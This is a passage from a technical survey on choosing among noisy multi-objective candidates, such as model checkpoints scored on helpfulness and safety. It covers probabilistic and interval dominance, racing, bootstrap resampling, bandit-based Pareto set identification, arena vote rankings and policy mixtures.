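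### The probability of dominance

In 2001, Jürgen Teich and Evan Hughes each replaced the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that one candidate truly dominates the other. Let $x\succ z$ mean that $x$ dominates $z$. If the errors on different objectives are independent, then

$$P(x\succ z)=\prod_k p_k,\qquad p_k=P\big(f_k(x)>f_k(z)\big).$$

To get $p_k$ from readings, we need an assumption about the noise. Teich assumed that each true value lies in a known interval and is equally likely to be anywhere in it. As Rakshit and colleagues set out, $p_k$ is 1 if the interval for $x$ lies entirely above the one for $z$, and 0 if it lies entirely below. If the intervals overlap, an integral gives the answer. For two intervals of width $w$ whose midpoints differ by $g\le w$ in favour of $x$, it comes to

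$$p_k=1-\frac{(w-g)^2}{2w^2}.$$

Hughes, in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Ranking with Uncertainty and Noise*, instead used normal noise with a known variance. Fieldsend and Everson, in *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, extended his formula to averages of several readings. The true value of $x$ is then normally distributed around its average reading $\bar y_k(x)$ with variance $\sigma_x^2/n_x$, and likewise for $z$. The difference between the two true values is also normal, so

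$$p_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y_k(x)-\bar y_k(z)}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2/n_x+\sigma_z^2/n_z}}\right).$$

Suppose checkpoint B has measured scores of (6, 5) and C has (5, 4). If no error can exceed one point, Teich's formula gives 0.875 per objective and a 77% probability that B dominates C. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one point, Hughes's formula gives 0.76 per objective and 58% overall. A gap of two points on both objectives would make dominance certain under Teich's assumption, but under normal noise the probability stays below 100% however large the gap.

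Fieldsend and Everson treat all true values as equally plausible before the evaluation, which makes a lead look more reliable than it is. If the checkpoints' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, half of B's measured lead is probably luck, and the 58% falls to 48%.

The assumed distribution matters too. Khosravi, Raß and Teich (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested these formulas on five pairs of distributions. The uniform and normal versions were the most accurate when their assumption held, but when it did not, they could be far off regardless of the number of samples. Counting how often a sample from one candidate exceeds a sample from the other did not have this limit on its accuracy.

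Fieldsend and Everson also use counting when the noise is unknown. They compare every reading of $x$ with every reading of $z$ and take the share of pairs in which $x$ dominates. This share describes single readings rather than averages. If B's true values are better than C's by one noise standard deviation on both objectives, the share is still 58% after a million readings, even though the averages would clearly show that B is better. A developer who wants to know which checkpoint is better on average should compare averages.

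When noise is normal but its size is unknown, Fieldsend and Everson estimate the size by pooling the spread of readings across all candidates, and they update the estimate during the search. On a three-objective problem, with five readings for each of 5,000 candidates, this produced a front close to the true one. Ordinary dominance, with one reading for each of 25,000 candidates, produced many scores that no candidate can actually reach.

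### From pairs to a ranking

An evolutionary algorithm has to order a whole population, so Hughes combined the pairwise probabilities into a rank. Karshenas, Bielza and Larrañaga, in *Interval-based ranking in noisy evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, describe the formula, which is equivalent to

$$R(x)=\sum_{z\ne x}\Big[P(z\succ x)+\tfrac12\,P(\text{neither dominates})\Big].$$

Lower ranks are better. A rival adds 1 to the rank of $x$ if it certainly dominates $x$, 0 if $x$ certainly dominates it, and one half if the two are certainly incomparable.

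Even with exact scores, this rank can put a dominated candidate ahead of a Pareto-optimal one. Among the six checkpoints A to F used to explain NSGA-II, A has the best helpfulness score and is incomparable with the other five, so its rank is 2.5. B and C dominate E, whose rank is 3. If the developer adds two more weak checkpoints that resemble F, E dominates both and stays at 3, while A dominates neither and falls behind E with a rank of 3.5.

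With two objectives, each rival contributes the average of its probabilities of beating the candidate on each objective. Hughes's rank is then, apart from a constant, the average of the candidate's expected ranks on helpfulness and safety. This equally weighted sum of ranks favours all-rounders over specialists.

### Dominance between intervals

Karshenas and colleagues proposed a rule that compares intervals without calculating a probability. Each noisy score becomes an interval from $l_k$ to $u_k$, for example a 95% confidence interval. When higher scores are better, the degree to which $x$ beats $z$ on objective $k$ is the share of the interval for $x$ that lies above the top of the one for $z$:

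$$\deg_k(x,z)=\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{u_k(x)-u_k(z)}{u_k(x)-l_k(x)}\right\}\right\}.$$

Candidate $x$ dominates $z$ if this degree reaches a chosen level $\alpha$ on every objective. A checkpoint scoring 70 ± 4 beats one scoring 67 ± 4 to a degree of 3/8, which is enough for $\alpha=0.1$ but not for $\alpha=0.5$.

They compared the interval rule with Hughes's rank on five three-objective problems from the WFG collection. They used both methods in an algorithm based on NSGA-II and in one that learns a statistical model of good candidates, with 10 runs per setting. The interval rule did better on most problems and noise levels. On WFG7, with the NSGA-II-based algorithm and 90% intervals, its inverted generational distance was 1.00 at the lowest noise level and 1.14 at the highest, compared with 1.67 and 1.76 for Hughes's rank. On WFG1, the difference almost disappeared as noise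 increased.

Karshenas and colleagues suggest that sums of many probabilities can be nearly equal, so that selection discards good candidates. The comparison also changes both the ranking rule and the use of crowding distance. The interval rule sorts candidates into layers and uses crowding distance within each layer, which protects the ends of the front. Hughes's rank orders all candidates without crowding distance and can drop a specialist like A.

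The interval rule can let a noisier candidate dominate one with a better average. Suppose $x$ scores 70 ± 20 and $z$ scores 74 ± 2. The interval for $x$ runs up to 90, and 35% of it lies above 76, the top of the interval for $z$. If the same happens on every objective, $x$ dominates $z$ at $\alpha=0.1$. A developer who uses a low $\alpha$ should therefore also require the dominating candidate to have the better average.

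### Rules that learn from samples

Eskandari and Geiger introduced two relations, stochastic dominance and significant dominance, in *Evolutionary multiobjective optimization in noisy problem environments* (2009). According to Karshenas and colleagues, the method uses expected scores to separate the stochastically dominated candidates from the rest, then orders the dominated ones by how many others each dominates and how many dominate it. Eskandari and Geiger compared their algorithm with NSGA-II on published test problems.

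Boonma and Suzuki, in *A Confidence-based Dominance Operator in Evolutionary Algorithms for Noisy Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, wanted a rule that makes no assumption about the noise distribution. Their *alpha-dominance* takes 30 readings of each candidate and has two steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate the two sets of readings by a straight boundary. If $e$ is the share of the $n$ readings on the wrong side, calculate the interval $e\pm t\sqrt{e/n}$, where $t$ depends on the confidence level. If the interval excludes zero, the sets overlap too much and neither candidate dominates.
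2. Otherwise, $x$ dominates $z$ if at least one reading of $x$ dominates each reading of $z$, and the reverse is not true.

In their example, each candidate has seven readings, and the classifier misclassifies two of the 14. The interval for the error rate is 0.143 ± 0.177, which includes zero, so the comparison moves to the second step.

They tested alpha-dominance inside NSGA-II on six problems, with normal, uniform and Poisson noise at two levels each. They compared it with Teich's rule and an earlier rule for normal noise by Eskandari, Geiger and Bird. Alpha-dominance had the lowest generational distance in all 36 combinations and a significantly lower inverted generational distance in 33. The other three all had strong normal noise. Two of these were inconclusive, and in the third Teich's rule was better, at 0.047 against 0.063.

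These results have two problems. First, Boonma and Suzuki raise the confidence level from 90% towards 99% as the search converges, which makes the rule more lenient, not stricter as they intended. A higher confidence level widens the interval, so it is more likely to include zero. With 60 readings in total, the rule tolerates one misclassified reading at 90% and five at 99%. Their pseudocode also reverses the test described in their text, and it is unclear which version produced the results. Second, they count alpha-dominance's lower diversity scores as wins, although they define the measure so that higher values mean more spread. Alpha-dominance scored below both rivals in all 12 two-objective cases with normal or Poisson noise.

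### Racing for a place in the next generation

NSGA-II chooses survivors by dominance and then by crowding distance, so its choice can be unreliable even when dominance is judged reliably. *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer, 2014) estimates the probability that a candidate survives the whole selection procedure.

In each round, their method takes a new reading of every undecided candidate and runs the usual selection. After $t$ rounds, the share of rounds in which a candidate survived estimates its selection probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of that estimate, at confidence level $1-\delta$, to

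$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

If three of six candidates can survive, the algorithm keeps a candidate once its lower limit exceeds the upper limits of three others, and drops it once its upper limit is below the lower limits of three others. It then takes no new readings for that candidate, and draws at random from the old ones when later rounds need them.

The experiments compared racing with simpler methods on five ZDT problems, each with normal, Cauchy and Gumbel noise. Cauchy noise produces extreme outliers, and Gumbel noise is skewed. The simpler methods took either one reading of each candidate or a fixed number, which they combined as an average or a median. With the best settings for each method, racing was significantly better than a fixed number of readings in 5 of the 15 noisy cases, equivalent in 8 and slightly worse in 2. Both of the worse results were with normal noise,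 where a plain average is hard to improve on.

The confidence level had a large effect on how early racing could stop. At 95%, it takes eight rounds to separate the limits of a candidate that survives every round from those of one that never survives. A race with a maximum of five readings per candidate therefore never allows an early decision, and every candidate is read five times. At 25%, two rounds are enough. This explains why, without noise, racing could stop early at 25% but at 95% sometimes wasted as many readings as the fixed rule.

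Racing reduces the advantage of checkpoints with lucky extreme readings. In the earlier example of five checkpoints, a single misreading let E displace A, even though A's true helpfulness is one point higher. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one point, E has a higher helpfulness reading than A in only about a quarter of rounds.

### Bootstrapping the probability of dominance

The resampling rule by Budszuhn and colleagues uses the probability of dominance to decide which candidates to measure again. It works inside NSGA-II and estimates the probability by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly redrawing from the data already collected to estimate uncertainty.

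For a candidate with $N$ readings, the standard bootstrap draws $N$ of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. Doing this 100 times gives 100 artificial averages, whose spread indicates how uncertain the real average is. The estimated probability that $x$ dominates $z$ is the share of pairs of artificial averages in which $x$ is better on every objective. Since the method compares averages, this estimate tends to move closer to 0 or 1 as readings accumulate.

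Redrawing from one reading can produce only one artificial average, while two readings allow three different averages and three allow ten. The method therefore uses errors from other candidates. It stores the last 100 deviations of readings from their candidates' averages, scaled up because small samples understate the spread. Each artificial average combines one stored deviation with $N-1$ of the candidate's own. A candidate with a single reading relies entirely on the stored deviations, so a hopeless candidate never needs a second reading. To fill the store, the algorithm begins with more than 100 candidates and evaluates the best 100 twice.

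In each generation, the algorithm calculates the probability that a candidate dominates each member of the current front. It takes another reading only if the highest of these probabilities lies between a lower and an upper threshold. The candidate is not promising enough if the value is below the lower threshold, and it is already clear enough that the candidate dominates a member of the front if the value is above the upper one.

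Budszuhn and colleagues tested the method on the CEC'09 problems with normal noise, two kinds of skewed noise and no noise. They used six noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 2, and 30 runs per setting. They compared it with Rolling Tide and with NSGA-II using either a fixed number of readings or one of the dynamic rules, judging each method by its hypervolume at the end of each full run.

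Under normal noise, the bootstrap rule was best in 549 comparisons, 60 fewer than Rolling Tide. Under skewed noise, it was best in 1,194 comparisons, 420 fewer than NSGA-II with a fixed number of readings. Without noise, it was best in 107, compared with 104 for a fixed number of readings, 72 for Rolling Tide and 17 for the dynamic rules.

| Rival | Bootstrap rule significantly better | Bootstrap rule significantly worse |
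|---|---|---|
| Rolling Tide | 64.7% of settings | 24.7% |
| Dynamic rules | 71.0% | 8.7% |
| Fixed number of readings | 20.7% | 22.4% |

The percentages depend on the mix of settings. Twice as many settings had skewed noise as had normal noise, which put Rolling Tide at a disadvantage. The bootstrap rule's main strength is that it was never far behind the best rule, so it suits a developer who does not know how the noise is distributed.

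Some of that flexibility may come from the thresholds. The lower threshold could be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. With symmetric errors, the probability of dominance exceeds one half only if the candidate has a better average on every objective. At 0.5, the rule therefore takes few extra readings and behaves much like NSGA-II with one reading per candidate, the method that did best under skewed noise. Budszuhn and colleagues also found that performance depended strongly on the thresholds when they used a single setting for all problems.

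Any fixed threshold is harder to reach with more objectives. If errors are independent, a candidate exactly as good as a front member has a 25% probability of dominating it on two objectives, but 6% on four. With four objectives, the method would not give such a candidate a second reading even at a lower threshold of 0.1.

The noise in these tests was the same size for every candidate, which is when borrowing error estimates from other candidates works best. If a checkpoint gave unusually erratic answers, its scores would look more certain than they are until it had several measurements of its own.

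### Strict thresholds leave the choice to diversity

Suppose the five checkpoints A (8, 2), B (6, 5), C (5, 4), D (2, 8) and E (7, 1) are each measured once, the readings happen to be correct, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one point. B dominates C with a probability of 58%, and A dominates E with the same probability. If the developer requires a probability of 90%, no checkpoint dominates another and all five share the first front.

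NSGA-II then selects by crowding distance, which is infinite for the extreme points A, D and E, 1.10 for C and 0.90 for B. With four places, it keeps A, D, E and C and drops B, although B is better than C on both objectives. Ordinary dominance would have kept A, B and D in the first front. Six readings of each checkpoint would raise both probabilities above 90% if the averages stayed the same.

Karshenas and colleagues found the same effect. Low and medium values of $\alpha$ gave better fronts on most problems, because high values left more candidates tied and made the order depend on crowding distance. Higher values became more useful in larger populations.

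Fieldsend and Everson use different thresholds for entering and leaving the archive. At a confidence level of 90%, a candidate enters only if its probabilities of being dominated by the existing members add up to less than 10%. A member leaves only when its own sum reaches 90%. A candidate exactly as good as one member on two objectives has a 25% probability of being dominated by that member alone, so it cannot enter. These thresholds help keep lucky candidates out of the archive, but they also make it harder to remove members that got in by luck. Fieldsend and Everson point out that the sum can grow large in a big archive even if no single member is likely to dominate the candidate.

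### Multiplying probabilities when errors are correlated

The product formula requires independent errors. Khosravi and colleagues consider independence unrealistic for most engineering problems, because objectives usually depend on some of the same uncertain inputs. A reward model that scores several objectives with one network could violate the assumption too.

Suppose one checkpoint scores two points higher than another on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, and each score is a single reading with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one point. The probability that the higher-scoring checkpoint is truly better is 0.92 for each objective. The table shows how the joint probabilities change with the correlation between the errors on different objectives.

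| Error correlation | Leader truly dominates | Other checkpoint truly dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as the product formula assumes | 78% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1% |
| 1 | 92% | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the product formula understates the chance of a complete reversal by a factor of about 20. It also understates the chance that the leader dominates, so with a threshold of 80% it would wrongly keep both checkpoints.

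A developer who does not know the correlation can still bound the probability that $x$ dominates $z$. It is at least $1-\sum_k(1-p_k)$ and at most the smallest $p_k$, which here means between 76% and 92%. If each $p_k$ were 0.99, the range would be 97% to 99%, and the correlation would hardly matter. Khosravi and colleagues avoid the product by applying a threshold to each objective separately and then using ordinary dominance.

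Correlated noise does not affect Hughes's rank when there are two objectives, because the product formula misstates the probability of each policy dominating the other by the same amount, and these errors cancel. They do not cancel with three or more objectives. Bootstrapping preserves the correlation if each draw takes the noise on all objectives from the same reading. Karshenas and colleagues used independent noise in their tests and suggest correlated noise as future work.

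### Noise in the scores and changes to the design

Some research on "uncertain" objectives deals with a different problem, *robust optimisation*. Noisy scoring returns $f(x)+\varepsilon$, where the candidate stays the same and the measurement varies. In robust optimisation, the candidate itself changes by an unpredictable amount $\delta$, so its true quality becomes $f(x+\delta)$. For example, a factory may cut a part slightly too thick. It makes sense to average out measurement noise because it doesn't affect the user, but a badly cut part does affect them.

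*Population-Based Search Method Using Uncertainty-related Pareto Front for Robust Multi-objective Optimization* (Xu and Jiang, 2025) gives an example of two designs under ten disturbances, where lower values are better. The first design has a value of 2 every time, and the second has a value of 1 nine times and 5 once. The second has the better average, 1.4, but Xu and Jiang consider the first more robust because it is consistent. They therefore compare designs by the level of performance that each matches or beats with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

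For a trained policy, the corresponding disturbance might be rounding the weights to save memory or further training by a customer. If a checkpoint's safety score falls sharply after one of ten roundings, the low score reflects a real change in the checkpoint rather than measurement error, but a rule designed for measurement noise would average it with the other nine scores.

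## Guarantees for finding the Pareto set of a fixed list of candidates

After training, the developer has a fixed list of policies and only needs to decide which to evaluate again. For such a list, researchers can prove how many readings are enough to find the whole Pareto set at a chosen risk of error, even if every reading has normally distributed noise. The figures for policies P, Q and R below are original calculations.

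### The bandit setting and the gap

Statisticians treat this problem as a *multi-armed bandit*. Each candidate is an arm, and pulling an arm means evaluating that candidate once, for example by scoring its answer to a new prompt on every objective. After each pull, the algorithm either picks the next candidate to evaluate or stops and returns its estimate of the Pareto set.

In the *fixed-confidence* version of *Pareto set identification*, the developer chooses an acceptable risk of error $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm must return the correct set with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true means are, and should use as few readings as possible. In the *fixed-budget* version, the developer sets the number of readings, and the algorithm should make the risk of error as small as possible.

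Let $\mu_k(x)$ be the mean score of candidate $x$ on objective $k$, which is the average that unlimited readings would give. The largest lead of $x$ over $z$ on any objective is

$$M(x,z)=\max_k\,[\mu_k(x)-\mu_k(z)].$$

If this number is negative, $z$ is better on every objective, and $-M(x,z)$ is the margin by which $z$ dominates $x$. The *gap* $\Delta(x)$ of a dominated candidate is the largest such margin over all rivals. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) describes it as the smallest amount that must be added to each of the candidate's scores to make it look Pareto-optimal.

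Pareto-optimal candidates have gaps too. If $S^*$ is the Pareto set, the gap of a member $x$ is

$$\Delta(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{z\in S^*,\,z\ne x}\min\big[M(x,z),M(z,x)\big],\ \min_{z\notin S^*}\big[\max(0,M(z,x))+\Delta(z)\big]\Big\}.$$

The part with $z\in S^*$ measures how close $x$ comes to dominating another member of $S^*$ or being dominated by one. The part with $z\notin S^*$ is needed because $x$ may be the only candidate that dominates $z$, in which case the algorithm has to measure $x$ precisely enough to prove that $z$ is worse.

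### Three policies and one close call

Suppose a single answer's score has a standard deviation of 20 points on each objective. If two candidates' mean scores on an objective differ by $\Delta$ points, the developer needs about $18\times20^2/\Delta^2$ scored answers from each candidate for that difference to equal three standard errors.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Gap | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
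| P | 70 | 60 | 4 | 450 |
| Q | 66 | 56 | 4 | 450 |
| R | 30 | 90 | 30 | 8 |

P dominates Q by four points. R is far safer than the others and far less helpful, so eight readings are enough to show that it belongs in the Pareto set. Reading all three equally often until P and Q are separated takes 1,350 readings, while stopping R after eight takes 908. In a list of twenty where the other eighteen policies all have gaps of 30, equal reading takes 9,000 readings and stopping early takes 1,044.

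A high score is therefore not a good reason to evaluate a policy again. The elite-resampling rules used during evolutionary search would keep evaluating R because it is one of the best policies in the list, even though there is no doubt about whether it belongs to the Pareto set.

### Elimination in rounds

The developer doesn't know the gaps in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate them as it runs. Peter Auer and colleagues published the first method with a guarantee for this problem in 2016. It samples the remaining candidates uniformly and accepts or rejects them along the way, according to Kone and colleagues' 2024 paper on posterior sampling.

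Methods of this type work in rounds. In each round, only the undecided candidates get new readings, and each gets the same number. The algorithm then calculates an error limit such that, with high probability, every average is within the limit of its true value. It rejects a candidate if a rival is ahead on every objective by more than the error limits allow, and accepts a candidate if no rival could plausibly dominate it.

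If the algorithm accepted P and stopped comparing other candidates with it, no remaining candidate would dominate Q, and the algorithm might accept Q as well. It therefore has to keep comparing candidates with P until it has rejected Q, which is why P and Q have the same gap.

The number of readings depends on the sum of inverse squared gaps,

$$H=\sum_x \frac{1}{\Delta(x)^2}.$$

For $K$ candidates, Auer's method needs at most on the order of $H\log(K\log(H)/\delta)$ readings. Reducing the risk $\delta$ takes few extra readings, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm.

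### The smallest possible number of readings

A lower bound shows how much room for improvement is left. Any algorithm that is reliable on every list must collect enough evidence to rule out all the other sets of means that would produce a different Pareto set. The closest of these alternatives is the hardest to rule out. If the algorithm gives candidate $x$ a share $w_x$ of the readings, and noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and independent across objectives, the expected number of readings is at least

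$$T^*\Big[(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\Big],\qquad \frac{1}{T^*}=\max_w\ \min_{\lambda}\ \sum_x \frac{w_x}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert\mu(x)-\lambda(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the alternatives. The best shares $w$ make the closest alternative as easy to rule out as possible.

For P, Q and R, in the closest alternative, Q matches P on a single objective. At a 5% risk, which is less strict than three standard errors, the bound is about 530 readings. The best allocation uses fewer than three of them on R. If the three candidates get equal shares, the minimum rises to about 800.

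To come close to this bound, an algorithm must repeatedly find the closest alternative to its current estimates. Crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024), in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits*, describe two kinds of alternative. In the first, one Pareto-optimal candidate comes to dominate another, and the distance has a simple formula. In the second, a dominated candidate stops being dominated, which requires it to beat each Pareto-optimal candidate on at least one objective. With $p$ Pareto-optimal candidates and $d$ objectives, there are $d^p$ combinations of objectives on which this could happen. They proved that most of these combinations can never give the closest alternative, which reduces the work to the order of $Kp^d$ steps per reading. This is manageable for three objectives but not for ten.

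The number of readings their algorithm needs reaches the lower bound as the allowed risk of a mistake approaches zero, but it can be well above the bound at ordinary risks. They tested the algorithm on simulated data based on a trial that compared 20 Covid booster strategies, two of them Pareto-optimal, on three measures of immune response. At a 10% risk, it took 17,909 readings on average, compared with 39,000 for an earlier method and a lower bound of about 3,700. It made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, so it was much more conservative than the 10% limit required.

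Much of the improvement over the earlier method probably came from the stopping rule. Crepon and colleagues used a less rigorous threshold than the one behind the figure of 39,000. Kone and colleagues later gave the earlier method a similarly relaxed threshold. At risks of 1% and 0.1%, it then did slightly better on the same data than their own posterior-sampling method, which had averaged 20,456 readings at a 10% risk.

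### When noise on one objective predicts noise on another

The errors in measured helpfulness and safety may be correlated. For example, if a policy sometimes refuses a borderline request at random, a refusal is likely to raise the safety score and lower the helpfulness score, which makes the correlation $r$ between the two errors negative.

The posterior-sampling method of Kone and colleagues takes the correlation into account, provided the developer knows the covariance matrix of the noise. It replaces the search for the closest alternative with random draws. Each step works as follows:

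1. Calculate every candidate's average scores and the Pareto set that they imply.
2. Draw a complete set of plausible true means from a normal distribution around the averages. The spread shrinks as readings accumulate, and the errors on different objectives have the known correlation.
3. Check whether the drawn means imply the same Pareto set. If a large number of draws in a row all do, stop and return that set.
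4. If a draw implies a different set, shift future readings towards the candidates that best distinguish the averages from an alternative drawn in this way. Then take another reading.

In the experiments, the method required $\ln(t/\delta)/\delta$ agreeing draws after $t$ readings. At a 1% risk ($\delta = 0.01$) and 10,000 readings, that is about 1,400 draws. The draws require only computing time, and the method ran orders of magnitude faster than the algorithm by Crepon and colleagues. The guarantee requires more conservative settings than the experiments used, although the observed error rates were still far below $\delta$.

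Kone and colleagues varied the correlation between the noise in two objectives in a simulated list of five candidates. Strong negative correlation reduced the number of readings needed to as little as a third of what independent noise required, but there was no reduction for methods that ignore the correlation.

They don't expect this in every list, but it can happen when two precisely measured policies both dominate a third. Suppose one leads the third by only a point on helpfulness, the other leads it by only a point on safety, and each has a large lead on its other objective. The third policy can look Pareto-optimal only if its averages are at least a point too high on both objectives. Negative correlation makes that less likely. For small risks of error, the number of readings needed to rule it out is proportional to $1+r$, so compared with $r=0$ it halves at $r=-0.5$ and rises by half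 at $r=0.5$. For P, Q and R, however, the lower bound doesn't depend on the correlation, because Q has to overtake P on only one objective.

Adaptive sampling also helps less as the number of objectives grows. On random lists of ten candidates with three to six objectives, the posterior-sampling method did about as well as uniform sampling. With six objectives, an average of 9.2 of the ten candidates were Pareto-optimal, which left few to rule out early. Kone and colleagues excluded the lists with the largest $H$ to keep running times reasonable. Adaptive sampling might have saved more samples on those lists, because they contain the candidates that are hardest to classify as Pareto-optimal or not.

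The proof requires a known covariance matrix, which limits where it applies. A developer could estimate the matrix from scores on individual prompts, but the proof doesn't cover the error in that estimate. It also doesn't cover policies whose noise differs. Kone and colleagues leave the case of unknown covariances that differ between candidates to future work.

### Safety floors

A Pareto set can contain policies that nobody would release. The most helpful checkpoint in the list, for example, is Pareto-optimal however unsafe it is. To exclude such policies, a developer may set a minimum for each objective and look for the Pareto set of the policies that meet every minimum. This set is the ordinary Pareto set without the policies that miss a minimum, because any policy that dominates one meeting all the minimums also meets them.

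Finding the policies that meet the minimum before comparing them with one another can waste many readings. Suppose the minimum for safety is 55.5 and Q's mean safety is 56. Showing by three standard errors that Q meets the minimum would take 14,400 readings of Q. Those readings are unnecessary, because 450 readings each of P and Q are enough to show that P dominates Q.

The 2025 paper by Kone and colleagues avoids this waste by requiring only one valid reason for each rejection. Its algorithm must label each rejected candidate either as failing a minimum or as dominated by a candidate that meets them all, and either label is acceptable if both are true. At each step, the algorithm takes one reading of a candidate whose status is still uncertain and another of the rival that comes closest to dominating it. For the rejected candidates, the main term in the proven bound on the number of readings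 counts only the set of reasons that takes the fewest readings to establish. To keep a candidate, the algorithm must establish both that the candidate meets the minimums and that no eligible rival dominates it.

The algorithm was tested on simulations based on two clinical trials. One trial compared four doses of an arthritis drug with a placebo, and its simulation set minimums for efficacy and safety. The 75 mg dose was close to one of these minimums, while the 150 mg dose met both and dominated it. The two-stage procedure used many readings to determine whether the 75 mg dose qualified, but the new algorithm could reject that dose as dominated. In each simulation, the new algorithm needed fewer readings than either the two-stage procedure or an elimination method adapted from Auer's.

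Such a floor applies to the mean score. A policy with high average safety can pass even if it occasionally gives a very dangerous answer, unless the developer scores such answers as a separate objective.

### Votes between language models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. In public arenas, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) extends Pareto set identification to these votes. Each objective is a kind of prompt, so a vote on a coding question counts towards the coding objective.

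They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every language model $i$ has an unknown strength $\theta_{i,k}$ on objective $k$ and beats model $j$ with probability

$$p_k(i,j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{j,k})}}.$$

Estimating the strengths directly would mean fitting a statistical model to all the votes. They use average win rates instead, also known as Borda scores. The win rate of model $i$ on objective $k$ is its average chance of beating the other $K-1$ models:

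$$b_k(i)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p_k(i,j).$$

If $i$ is stronger than $j$ on an objective, it has a better chance than $j$ of beating any other model and more than an even chance of beating $j$ itself. Ranking by win rate therefore gives the same order as ranking by strength on every objective, so the Pareto set is the same. A single vote against a randomly drawn opponent is an unbiased estimate of the win rate, so the problem becomes an ordinary bandit problem with observations of 0 or 1.

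The argument only requires that a stronger model always has a better chance of winning. If one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, the win rates can depend on which opponents are in the list.

Shan and colleagues define dominance slightly more strictly than usual. A model leaves the Pareto set only if another is better on *every* objective, so a tie on one objective keeps it in. They chose this because a user who cares only about the tied objective has no reason to reject either model. Ties would also create gaps of zero, which no number of votes can resolve.

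Their algorithm works in phases. By the end of phase $m$, every undecided model has about $2\cdot4^m\ln(4Kdm^2/\delta)$ votes on each of the $d$ objectives. The algorithm then calculates the gaps from the estimated win rates. If the largest gap exceeds about $2^{1-m}$, it accepts or rejects that model, recalculates the remaining gaps and repeats the check without new votes. If two models have equal gaps, it rejects an apparently dominated one before accepting the other, so that a model like P isn't settled before Q. Opponents still come from the whole original list, including settled models, because dropping those models would change what the win rates measure during the run.

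With 35 models, five objectives and a 5% risk, the algorithm can detect a gap of 6.25 percentage points in phase 5, after about 26,000 votes per model and objective. A simple test at three standard errors would need only about 1,200. The algorithm needs more votes because its guarantee covers all models, objectives and phases at once.

Shan and colleagues also prove that the method's worst-case number of votes is within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible for any reliable method. If all gaps in strength are at least $\Delta$, that number is on the order of $dK/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The hard case is a list in which one model beats all the others by the same small amount. Raising any other model's strength on any single objective could make it Pareto-optimal, so a reliable method has to rule out all $d(K-1)$ possibilities. But the upper and lower bounds on the number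 of votes match only in how they grow. For 35 models, five objectives and a 5% risk, the upper bound is more than 10,000 times the lower one.

They then tested the method on logs from three arenas, keeping only votes with a clear winner and models that had all been compared with one another on every objective. They treated the win rates in each log as the true rates and sampled votes from it with replacement. The table gives the average number of draws over 100 runs at a 5% risk. The uniform method uses the same estimates and stopping rule but keeps drawing votes for every model until it stops.

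| Dataset | Models | Objectives | Records in the log | Pareto set | Draws with elimination | Draws with uniform sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 73,135 | 3 | 87 million | 1,436 million | 16.5 |
| SearchArena | 8 | 9 | 4,305 | 5 | 124 million | 493 million | 4.0 |
| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 23,458 | 3 | 8.8 million | 40 million | 4.6 |

Every run found the Pareto set of the log. Elimination saved the most on the longest list, where 32 of the 35 models were dominated. The savings were smaller against another uniform method, which fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to all the votes and had no proven guarantee. That method needed 18.3 times as many draws as elimination on Arena, but only 1.2 times as many on SearchArena and 1.7 times as many on VisionArena. In one simulation with 16 models, all equally hard to classify, it needed half as many votes as elimination.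 As the theory predicts, the number of votes elimination needed rose slowly as the allowed risk fell. In a simulation with 64 models and ten objectives, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% took 29% more votes.

The runs used far more draws than these arenas have records. On SearchArena, Shan and colleagues' algorithm drew each record almost 29,000 times on average, and its final win rates estimated those in the log with a standard error of roughly 0.04 percentage points. But the log holds only about 120 votes per model and objective, so as an estimate of what users in general prefer, a win rate has a standard error of at least 4 or 5 points. The runs show that the algorithm can efficiently recover the Pareto set of a log, but not that another sample of users would produce the same set.

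The choice of objectives and the treatment of ties also affect the Pareto set. On Arena, the set consisted of versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, but it shrank to Gemini 2.5 Pro with only general, coding and mathematics prompts. Counting ties and "both bad" votes as half a win for each side added a fourth model to the original three, but did not change the Pareto set on the other two datasets.

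### Mixtures of policies

All the methods so far compare single policies. A developer can also send each request to one of several policies at random. The expected scores of such a mixture are the weighted averages of its members' expected scores. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) shows that a mixture can dominate an option that no single option dominates. In its example, three options have expected scores of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected scores of (0.25, 0.5), which dominate it.

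The same happens among the six checkpoints used to introduce Pareto dominance. C, with a helpfulness of 62 and a safety of 66, was in the Pareto set, but no weighted sum ranked it first. An even mixture of B (78, 60) and D (50, 88) has expected scores of (64, 74), which are better than C's on both objectives. If a mixture beats a candidate on every objective, then for any set of weights at least one member of the mixture has a higher weighted sum than the candidate, so the candidate cannot rank first.

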